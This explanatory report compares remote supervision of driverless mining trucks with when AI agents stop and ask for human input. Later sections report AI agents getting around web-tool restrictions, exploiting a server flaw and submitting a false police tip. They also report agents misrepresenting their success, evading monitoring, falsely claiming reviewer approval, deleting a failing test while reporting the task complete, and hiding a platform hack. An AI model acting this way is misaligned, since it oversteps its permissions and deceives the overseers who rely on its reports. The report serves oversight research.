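| Deactivate a vehicle that has lost contact | Its bubble is holding a truck still while someone boards | That the truck can resume |
| Restart trucks after an outage | An excavator's operator is outside the cab | Whether the operator is clear and ready |
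| Drive a recovered truck away | Other trucks are not yet receiving its position | That the broadcast has not started |
| Send a truck round a new loop | A driver nearby does not know about the loop | The truck's intended path |

Engineers can turn each row into a design requirement. For the first row, they could require that nobody can deactivate a vehicle until the control system lists every truck that will start moving as a result and whether a crew is near it. Engineers working from a list of failures might never have found this requirement, because deactivating the vehicle was not a malfunction.

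Spotting the dangerous combinations among hundreds of commands before a mine opens is much harder than filling in such a table after the accidents. STPA also doesn't estimate how often each combination will happen, so a mine still needs other evidence to decide what to fix first. Hassall and colleagues, cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, compared four methods, two traditional and two newer, including STPA. They found some hazardous interactions between people and automation with every method, but each had strengths and weaknesses, so they suggested combining the methods.

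With the other newer method, Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience, analysts consider the different ways people might carry out a task, including ways the procedure does not mention. It might have helped with the 2019 recovery, where deactivating the nearby vehicles probably looked like a sensible shortcut. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend using both newer methods alongside the traditional ones, but they also say more research is needed to assess such methods, and there is no proof yet that mines using them have fewer accidents.

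"Working as designed" is a weak defence for an operator or a manufacturer, because a component can meet a specification that is itself wrong. Somebody chose the features that WorkSafe WA lists among the contributory causes of the 2019 near miss, including limited backup in the communications network and the ability of staff to override critical safety controls.

### What the incident reports leave out

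Outsiders can see only 61 incidents in the Western Australian database, the latest from 2021. At least five of the 53 that involved trucks began with a restart or a person taking control. Mines report only some events, so that share, about 9%, is not a reliable measure of how much of the danger comes from handovers.

Many entries are too short to explain what happened. The one-sentence entry for Christmas Creek records that a truck reversed into a parked one but does not mention the Wi-Fi. WorkSafe WA published its fuller account of the 2019 near miss almost 17 months after it happened, and other mines could have been using the same recovery procedure in the meantime.

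People also fail to report near misses. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres in front of a driverless truck, which had braked to avoid it. The driver didn't stop or tell a supervisor, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop. Driverless trucks may therefore appear to have more near misses than manual ones simply because they record them. If so, the companies' favourable comparisons would slightly understate the advantage of driverless trucks.

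Pascoe's 2020 thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, was the first evaluation of these incidents at a mine. It appeared twelve years after the first commercial driverless truck fleets started work.

Regulators' reports since 2021 are usually no more detailed. WorkSafe WA's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction* describes four vehicle incidents in a line or two each, none involving a driverless truck. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2023) does include autonomous machines. It lists the events that mines must report, including a failure to stop on command and unexpected switching between autonomous and manual modes. The same issue describes a loader operator who was waiting for a guide into an autonomous zone and followed a supervisor's vehicle in by mistake. The supervisor heard the loader, signalled for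 it to pull over and led it out.

Later incident reports from the Government of British Columbia describe similar problems. In December 2025, a worker who lubricates machines boarded a driverless truck "without the required protection" (*Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents*, 2025). In June 2026, two unauthorised vehicles entered an autonomous zone (*Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents*, 2026). Later that month, a light vehicle entered the path of a loaded driverless truck at an intersection, and the truck stopped about three metres away (*Weekly incident report*, 2026).

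The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reported Incidents* (2026) describes a driverless truck that rolled back about 34 metres in July, reaching about 5 km/h, and hit another. The entry does not include whether the brakes failed, the truck had just restarted or somebody had changed its mode. The boarding incident is just as hard to interpret, because the missing protection could have been a physical lock, a radio call or a change to suspended mode. These lists show that people still get into dangerous positions around driverless trucks, but not whether this is becoming more or less common.

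A count of successful handovers would make the reports much more useful. If a mine logged 10,000 recoveries with no incident, and each carried the same independent risk, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate would be about 3 in 10,000. With 100 recoveries, it would be about 3 in 100. Mines could probably produce the count from data they already have, because a control system has to track each truck's mode to run the fleet. They would need to list restarts after network failures separately from routine changes of driver. Otherwise, thousands of easy handovers in a workshop could hide a few dangerous ones on a ramp.

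## When do general-purpose AI agents stop and ask?

A general-purpose AI agent stops when a rule requires a person's approval, when the model chooses to ask a question, when an automatic check blocks an action, or when a person interrupts. A pause is rarely dangerous in itself, because a waiting program can't slide the way a mining truck stopped on a wet ramp can. The bigger risk is that an agent carries on when it should have stopped, partly because the model trying to finish the task often also decides whether to ask.

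### Four ways to stop

Claude Code, a software-writing agent from the AI company Anthropic, can stop in all four ways. By default, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This rule works even if the model has not detected a risk, but it also produces prompts for many harmless actions. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve; a mine controller who has cleared hundreds of tumbleweeds can face much the same problem.

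Users can avoid the prompts with a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so that they can't do anything dangerous, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. They can also switch off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which software checks the agent's actions instead of the user and can block them. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he points out that auto mode would not have prevented the unwanted action in 11% of cases.

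Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Those instructions could include an order not to ask questions, so relying on the model to ask is a weak defence. A fixed permission prompt appears regardless of what the model has read.

Companies can also adjust how readily an agent calls a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, which can change their escalation thresholds when staff are short. This fits the earlier stopping rule, under which a call is less worthwhile if other work has to wait for it. A customer might therefore reach a person on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

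### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest public study of how people supervise agents, covering millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

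That is plausible, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch as many mistakes. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. The most experienced users are also unusual. These figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

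Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention. A careful user would approve 93% of actions if 93% were fine. A user who read only half of the prompts, refused 14% of those and approved the rest unread would have the same approval rate, but would let through as many bad actions as they stopped.

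Anthropic also studied nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. That would greatly reduce approval fatigue, but it would miss some harmful actions that can be reversed, such as a faulty software update that costs a company a day's sales before it is undone.

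People had some part in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, but 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. All these classifications are approximate because Claude made them, without access to any review that customers carried out elsewhere.

Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, based on samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.

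| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
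| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. In most of the others, the agent asked how to do the job or what the user wanted, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its caution.

### Several agents and one person

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. If a user needed 30 seconds to read the result and reply (an assumed figure), the earlier fan-out formula would give 2.5 agents per person. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

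People are starting to run agents in parallel. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, an OpenAI agent that writes software and does other office work. More than 10% of its users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but over 28 days Codex still reached only 17.3% of OpenAI's active organisational users and fewer than 1% of its active personal users.

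Anthropic's staff are probably further along than most in working with agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents and, as Wang and colleagues note, to sort the agents' competing requests.

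Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the same study's finding that the agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. In the earlier queueing model, haul trucks would wait that long only if one controller had more than about 60 of them, twice the fan-out. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs far less than an idle truck. The more useful measure is how long the person's own work is held up.

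### Search, work or ask?

Wang and colleagues model what several agents should do when they share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The person is available in only some periods and answers one question at a time.

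Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

The denominator is the probability that all k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because every search misses it. The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, the first k searches miss it and the next one finds it.

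Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Out of 1,000 such tasks, 600 have an answer in the records, and the first search finds 300 of them. Of the 700 tasks left, 300 have an answer in the records, and the second search finds 150 of them, so its success rate is 21%.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the answer is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
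| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 7.9% |
| 4 | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.2% |

Whether another search is worthwhile depends on what a success would save. Take an agent that has already asked its question and has no other work. If each period of delay costs w, an answer costs η of the person's time, a search costs c and the person is available with probability a, the agent should search while it waits as long as

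q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

With w and η both 1, a of 0.5 and c of 0.1, a successful search saves 3, made up of 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait. The fifth search is worth 0.043 × 3, or about 0.13, which is above c. The sixth is worth 0.07, which is below c, so the agent should stop searching after five failures.

Until it has asked, the agent also has to consider how much an interruption would burden the person. If the burden is 1.5 or less, it should ask at once. It should ask after one failed search if the burden is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

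An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because it can use the waiting time. Wang and colleagues show this with two tasks that are identical except that one includes a period of other work. In both, there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, one search settles whether it is, and the person is available half the time. The agent with no other work should search first, so it needs the person in 50% of cases. The agent with other work should ask immediately and search only if the person is busy, so it uses the person in 75% of cases.

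Letting agents withdraw their questions can also increase the demands on people. In the same example, an agent that can't search after asking should search first, at an average total cost of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question when a search succeeds, it should ask first, at an average total cost of 3.55. This lowers the cost by just over 1% but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The total already includes a cost for interruptions, but a small increase in that cost would make searching first the better choice again.

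### Why an agent cannot set its own priority

The earlier method for allocating operators among robots gave each robot an index based only on its own state. Wang and colleagues prove that no such index always identifies the right question to answer first, because the best choice can depend on which other agents are waiting.

In the paper's example, the person is always available, getting an answer carries a total penalty of 0.1, and one search settles whether the information is in the records. Agent A's task is urgent, with a penalty of 4 for each period of delay, and its search has a 75% chance of success. Agent B's penalty is 1 per period, and its search has a 10% chance of success.

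If the person answers A first, B searches in the meantime and has a 90% chance of needing another period. The expected cost of that period is 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99. If the person answers B first, A has a 25% chance of needing another period, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 4.1, or 1.025. All the other costs are the same, so answering A first is slightly better.

Agent C now joins A and B. It loses 0.5 for each period of delay, and only the person can answer its question. If A goes first, B will probably still need the person, so C has a 90% chance of waiting an extra period, an expected loss of 0.45. If B goes first, A will probably find its own answer, and C's expected loss from extra waiting is only 0.125. The difference of 0.325 is much larger than A's previous lead of 0.035, so B should now go first.

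A score calculated from each agent's own task would have to rank A above B in the first case and B above A in the second, which is impossible because nothing about A or B has changed.

Calculating the best plan for the whole group would solve this, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest penalty for each task when that task has the person to itself, then the lowest penalty for each pair of tasks sharing the person. Subtracting the two separate penalties from the pair's penalty gives the amount that sharing adds. Suppose two agents have no other work and can't find their answers themselves, each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. Sharing then adds 2, because the less urgent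 agent waits two extra periods on average.

The policy estimates the group's cost by adding the cost of each task and the cost assigned to each pair of tasks, then chooses the next step with the lowest estimate. With 48 tasks, there are 1,128 pairs, which a personal computer can handle easily. The policy is optimal when at most two questions remain. If no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

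### How much coordination saves

The researchers compared the policy with simpler ones on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the true optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each agent considers only its own costs | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236% |
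| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

The new policy's costs were 18% to 31% lower on average than those of the last three rules in the table. Most of that gain comes from each agent weighing its own costs sensibly, because a policy that does only this is within 1.24% of the optimum. Coordination adds little on average for someone with three or four agents, though it can prevent an occasional high-cost mistake. It matters more for larger groups, and with 48 tasks it lowered costs by 12.1% compared with agents that considered only their own costs.

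The team also tried the policies on real language-model agents. Each agent, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model, had to find the cheapest supplier that could deliver a purchase within an unstated time limit. Each search returned six documents, which sometimes included the limit and always included decoys such as old drafts. A script played the manager. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and never mistook a decoy for the real limit.

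The policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tied with two others in one. It most clearly outperformed agents that considered only their own costs when the manager was available a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5. The average saving there was 11.2%, but it varied so much among the ten groups of tasks that the figure is imprecise. The model predicted a saving of 9.4%.

A rough calculation for agents with no other work left shows where the saving comes from. A first search had a 24% chance of success. Success would save the agent an answer, which carried a penalty of 0.5, and an average wait of four periods, each with a penalty of 1. The search was therefore worth 0.24 × 4.5, or 1.08, to that agent, which was less than the penalty for searching. If even one other agent was waiting behind it, success would also save the second agent about four periods, raising the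 search's value to about 2.04. Agents that ignored one another never searched in this setting, and each group asked four questions. Under the coordinated policy, each group averaged 3.6 searches and three questions.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The person's answers and anything the agents find are always correct, and the agents know how likely a search is to succeed and how often the person is available. In practice, somebody would have to estimate these probabilities. When the researchers gave the policy wrong estimates, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10.3% above. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, agents that considered only their own costs did slightly better.

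The person also answers one question at a time and becomes available at random. Someone who comes back from a meeting and answers six questions in a row doesn't fit that pattern. Agents working for someone like that should have their questions ready in advance.

### Do agents ask at the right moments?

The purchasing experiment can't show when agents stop and ask, because the policies determined when to ask and the models only carried out the steps. Its agents also never acted on a guess, which is often the main alternative to asking. Wang and colleagues show two Codex agents that both paused to ask the same person a question, though either could have guessed and carried on. The first has to total each day's sales for a report, but doesn't know which time zone to use for the start and end of the day. The second needs to know if a shopper may use a coupon on top of a loyalty discount.

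The earlier stopping rule applies to guesses too. Suppose the first agent's guess would be right 90% of the time and a wrong one would take 30 minutes to redo. Guessing would waste three minutes on average, so the agent should ask only if the interruption and the wait would take less time than that. If nobody noticed the mistake and the company planned its staffing from the wrong figures, the harm could be far greater.

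Several of the studies that Wang and colleagues review treat questions this way. Dong and colleagues compare the expected benefit of an answer with the mental effort the user needs to give it. Suri and colleagues use the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent's decision would be on average if it knew the answer. They apply it to the settings an agent must fill in when it uses a tool, such as the date in a flight search. They also separate doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the model's own predictions, which makes sense because the user can resolve only the first.

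Edwards and Schuster, in *Ask or assume?* (2026), give one part of a coding system the job of looking for gaps in the instructions and leave writing and running the code to the rest. This could make the system less likely to guess, since the part that looks for gaps doesn't have to finish the program. Gulati and colleagues, in *Ask early, ask late, ask right* (2026), find that an answer's value depends on what information was missing and how far the work has got. For example, an answer about the time zone is most useful before the agent has built a report around the wrong one.

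Evidence from everyday use is indirect. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how many it asks.

The interruptions give a rough idea of the questions that Claude failed to ask. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, and 32% of all interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. If that share holds for experienced users, they supplied such information in about 3% of turns. A question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but not those where Claude had no indication that it was wrong.

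### When agents carry on instead

Some agents look for a way past a clear obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In two of the report's four categories, Claude worked around a restriction. It reached data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around the limits on its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form.

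One of the forms went to a police department. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. The model left the name and contact fields blank. If the agent had needed approval before submitting any form to an outside organisation, a person would have had the chance to stop it.

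Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It has since restricted some types of internet access during testing, which works even when the model doesn't stop by itself. The report gives examples instead of a rate, so it doesn't show how often Claude stops, as it should, when it meets a restriction.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some added code to a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use of agents, so the rates may differ in an ordinary company.

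In one session, the agent's task was to update a set of software tests. It could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test. It noted the deletion in its reasoning but marked the conversion as complete in its summary for the user. The agent had detected the exception, but the escalation failed at the notification step, so the user had no reason to look further.

Developers also test how agents respond to obstacles, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving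 it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

Safety tests may therefore exaggerate how often agents fail to stop in real work. Some of Claude's unintended actions happened during evaluations, so they may not reliably show how it behaves in everyday use. But agents also hid failures from their users in the sessions of real work that Zhang studied.

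## Which practices carry over to AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

Five practices from mines, farms and warehouses look useful for AI agents: reaching a safe state before asking for help, sending calls to a first reviewer, getting a person's consent before resuming, showing the current mode to everyone affected, and preparing for simultaneous calls. The evidence for all five comes mainly from machines, so applying them to software is an inference.

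Wang and colleagues build on research about operators who divide their time among robots. They point out that an agent, unlike those robots, can find the missing information itself and stop needing help, even after it has asked. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares the power to stop a model with an emergency brake, and the model with a powerful company insider who has a known identity, limited privileges and a log of everything they do. In 2023, Microsoft had already called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

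Wang and colleagues, who compare agents to robots, assume that whatever an agent finds is correct, so their main problem is how to share a person's attention. Nadella compares agents to insiders and assumes that any insider can make mistakes and could be compromised by an attacker, so his main problem is how to limit an agent's access. Mines deal with both problems, so they are a useful third comparison, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Nadella has tested a mine's practices on agents.

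### Reach a safe state before asking

An autonomous haul truck brakes before it alerts a remote supervisor. Incident reports show that braking first prevents collisions, but that braking on a wet ramp can cause one.

Suppose a coding agent is standardising two million customers' phone numbers for an online shop. It copies them from an old database column to a new one in 200 batches of 10,000, each taking three seconds (the figures are illustrative). Partway through, it finds numbers without a country code and needs to ask which country they belong to. Whether it can safely wait for the answer depends on where it stops.

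| Where the agent stops | What happens while it waits |
|---|---|
| Between batches, with the shop still using the old column | The shop runs normally |
| In the middle of a batch | Customers in that batch cannot update their details |
| After switching the shop to a half-filled new column | Many customers appear to have no phone number |
| After deleting the old column | The shop runs normally, but any mistakes are hard to reverse |

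The agent should finish or cancel its current batch before asking its question, which delays the question by three seconds at most. If the agent crashes or somebody shuts it down, the database can cancel the unfinished batch by itself. For this to work, engineers have to divide the job into batches before it starts.

Some jobs have no harmless stopping point. If an agent is repairing a company's failed payment system, the company can't take payments while the agent waits for an answer. The company would have to decide in advance which repairs the agent may make alone and who takes over if it gets stuck. The agent also shouldn't choose its own stopping point when someone shuts it down because they suspect an attack. The database and the platform that runs the agent need to be able to stop it without its cooperation.

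### Send calls to a first reviewer

Deere says its reviewers can clear a false stop without involving the farmer. An agent's first reviewer could be a second model or a colleague on support duty. If the migration agent asks whether it may remove an index (a structure that speeds up searches), the reviewer could check whether any search has used it in the past 90 days. Questions the reviewer cannot settle would go to the engineer responsible for the database.

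A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, just as Deere's reviewers may all miss a post hidden by dust. Suppose each model wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. If 4% of harmful requests involve something that misleads both models, such as an out-of-date document, both models will approve at least that 4%, and the second will catch at most a fifth of the first one's mistakes.

Nadella's principles would bar a model from checking its own work. The same document could still mislead a reviewer model from a different company, so the reviewer should also have its own evidence, such as the database's search log. The reviewer should send its approval directly to the software that controls access to the database, since some agents have falsely claimed that a reviewer approved their work.

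### Get consent before resuming

Regulators' reports describe trucks that restarted by themselves while people were nearby, including the two that drove off during the recovery in Western Australia. Similarly, if the migration agent lost its connection and resumed as soon as the connection returned, it could overwrite repairs that an engineer had begun making to the half-filled column by hand. To prevent this, the software could keep the agent stopped until the engineer released it.

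But connections often fail for a few seconds, and an agent that needed consent after every failure could sit idle all night. A better rule might let it resume if nobody else had changed the table in the meantime, which the database can check from its own records. A mine has no equally simple way to confirm that nobody has walked up to a truck.

An approval can also go out of date. An engineer might approve a plan at 5 p.m., and a colleague might change the table before the agent carries out the plan at midnight. The approval should therefore expire if the data changes, and the agent should have to ask again.

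### Show the mode to everyone affected

The case for displaying a machine's mode comes from incidents in which people misjudged what a truck would do next. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe mode error as a risk in any system with more than one mode, so applying this practice to AI agents requires less inference than applying the others.

During the migration, a notice on the database's administration screen could read: "Agent updating phone numbers, batch 87 of 200. Do not edit this column." Both the person who started the agent and the other teams that use the table need to see it.

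But people may not read the notice, just as the recovery crew in Western Australia did not check the lights on the trucks. An agent's mode is also harder to sum up than a truck's. An agent may have permission to change a test database, read the live one and send no emails, and the word "autonomous" describes none of these limits. It may also have given work to sub-agents, which could carry on after its own status changes to "stopped". Locking the column against other edits would be more reliable than a notice, although a lock could delay an urgent repair.

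### Prepare for simultaneous calls

The San Francisco power cut and the calculation for 25 stopped trucks show how quickly a queue can build. If a shared password expired, 25 agents could all stop and ask for a new one. Software could group these requests into one, as with trucks stopped by the same network fault.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in their model, agents with unrelated questions can hold some back without raising the total cost. Together, the agents submit at most one new question per period, which the person answers in that period if available, so the person never gets 25 new notifications at once. The proof assumes that each agent's missing information is independent, so it does not cover an expired password that stops all of them.

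Keeping staff in reserve is harder to justify for agents than for trucks, because an idle agent costs little. A company can start new agents much faster than it can train people to supervise them. If 500 agents each asked one question a day that took two minutes to answer, the answers would take nearly 17 hours of staff time. Limiting the number of agents that run at once is probably more practical than hiring enough supervisors for the worst case.

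Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say mines need enough trained control-room staff and must keep training them as the systems change. Companies that regularly replace the model behind their agents will need to do the same for the staff who supervise those agents. Agents are spreading quickly enough for this to matter. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier.

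### Where an agent differs from a truck

A mine surveys and gates the area where its trucks work, but an agent's workspace has no such boundary. Permissions can limit the migration agent to one table, but they don't control what else uses that table. A courier may use the phone numbers to text customers about deliveries, and a fraud check may compare them with past orders. The agent could stay within its permissions and still disrupt both. To prevent this, the engineer would need a list of everything that uses the phone number column, and many companies don't have one.

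Mistakes in data are also harder to see than a rock on a road. If the agent assumed that every phone number without a country code was British, and 2% of the customers had Irish numbers, 40,000 customer records would contain a wrong number that looked normal. An engineer who checked 20 random records would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all the affected ones, and might not recognise an error anyway. Comparing each number's country with the customer's delivery address would probably catch most of them. Reviewers therefore need tests designed for likely mistakes, which someone has to anticipate.

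Understanding an agent's question can take longer than doing the work. A supervisor can often judge a picture of a tumbleweed in seconds, but an engineer may need 15 minutes to work out why an agent wants to change four lines of code. If the agent works for 30 minutes between questions, the earlier formula gives a fan-out of three. Cutting the engineer's time to five minutes would raise the fan-out to seven. If the engineer could make the change in ten minutes, asking the agent to do it saves no time unless the question is easier to understand.

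The biggest difference is that an agent can reason that a rule doesn't apply, which a truck's braking software can't do with its lane rule. For example, an agent that has to ask before deleting customer data might fill the old column with blanks and conclude that it hasn't deleted anything. It could then leave this out of its report, as the agent that removed a software test did in its summary for the user. A database permission that prevents the agent from changing the old column is therefore a stronger safeguard than a rule in its instructions.

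### What agents make easier

People can undo many of an agent's actions, but they can't undo a collision between two trucks. For example, while the old column exists, the engineer can discard the new one and start again. An agent can therefore accept more risk before it stops, provided somebody notices its mistakes in time.

The earlier stopping rule sets the threshold at S/H, the cost of a stop divided by the cost of the harm. If people notice a share d of mistakes in time and undoing each one costs U, the average cost of a mistake falls from H to

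dU + (1 − d)H.

Suppose a stop costs $10, an unnoticed mistake costs $10,000, and a mistake that someone catches and reverses in time costs $50. If no mistakes can be reversed, the agent should stop when the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 1,000. If people catch and reverse 90% of mistakes in time, the average mistake costs $1,045 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. At 99%, it rises to about 1 in 15. Noticing mistakes matters as much as being able to reverse them, so the phone-number error would still be expensive if nobody found it until after the agent had deleted the old column.

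An agent can also practise on a copy of the database, where the whole migration would take about ten minutes and the engineer could check the results before any customer was affected. The trial could reveal wrong numbers, but it would not show whether the migration locked customers out of their details, because no customers use the copy. It could also miss effects outside the database, such as texts sent by the courier.

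Unlike most machines, an agent can explain its request in words and answer follow-up questions. This could save a reviewer a lot of time, but the explanation may be inaccurate. Nadella calls transparent reasoning "non-negotiable" but says it is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. A reviewer should ask for something they can check independently, such as a search that lists every phone number without a country code.

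These advantages could make people careless. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues warn that a driver who trusts a driverless truck to stop could die if the truck lost traction. An engineer who trusts an agent to ask before doing anything risky may similarly neglect backups and have nothing to restore when the agent doesn't ask.

### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's brake

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, sets similar rules for the company's models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that could finish a task only by breaking a rule would therefore have to leave it unfinished. Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said the issue was urgent after about 700 OpenAI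 agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models must stay within the bounds their operators set and must not expand their goals. Any sub-agents must follow rules at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. If the models comply, this would keep sub-agents from carrying on after the main agent stops.

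The draft does not yet show whether they will. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models, but planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027.

If Microsoft gives a violation the same score as an honest failure in training, a model that can't finish a task within the rules loses nothing by trying a forbidden shortcut, and it gains whenever graders miss the violation. Suppose a finished task scores 1, an honest failure 0 and a detected violation −v. If graders detect a share d of violations and every shortcut finishes the task, a shortcut scores (1 − d) − dv on average. Honest failure scores better only when v exceeds (1 − d)/d, which is 1 if graders detect half of the violations and 9 if they detect a tenth.

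Nadella's October 2026 proposal relies less on the model's behaviour than the draft code does, which is meant to produce a model that stops when told to. He argues that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, even if that training has failed, and that the controls on its access and actions should sit outside the model. He also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, and prompt disclosure when a system fails. A company could reasonably use both approaches.

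A brake still depends on somebody noticing a problem. If the engineer took five minutes to notice the wrong phone numbers, the agent would already have copied a million customers' records. Stopping it then would protect the other million, but the company would need backups and a record of each change to repair the first million.

Nadella also says companies should not simply rely on assurances from model makers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). Burgess-Limerick and colleagues put more of the burden on suppliers, and want mines to require each one to provide a plan covering staffing, training, safety and the design of equipment for its users. An agent's supplier could provide a similar plan, including how many agents one person can supervise, but the customer would still have to test that number on its own work.

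### The case against frequent stopping

Every stop takes time from the person who answers it. If the engineer spent 30 seconds approving each of the 200 batches, a ten-minute migration would need 100 minutes of human attention. By the fiftieth batch, the engineer would probably have approval fatigue and might switch the prompts off.

Unnecessary questions also delay other agents that need the same person, and severe penalties for breaking rules could make agents too cautious. If a detected violation scored −9 and graders caught every violation, a model would score higher by giving up on any task with more than a 10% chance of a violation, even if the task was probably legitimate.

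An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. The migration agent could set aside the numbers without a country code, send one question about all of them and carry on with the rest. A truck that meets an unknown object on a single-lane ramp has to wait. The agent should continue only with work that will be useful whatever the answer is, because it may have to redo anything else.

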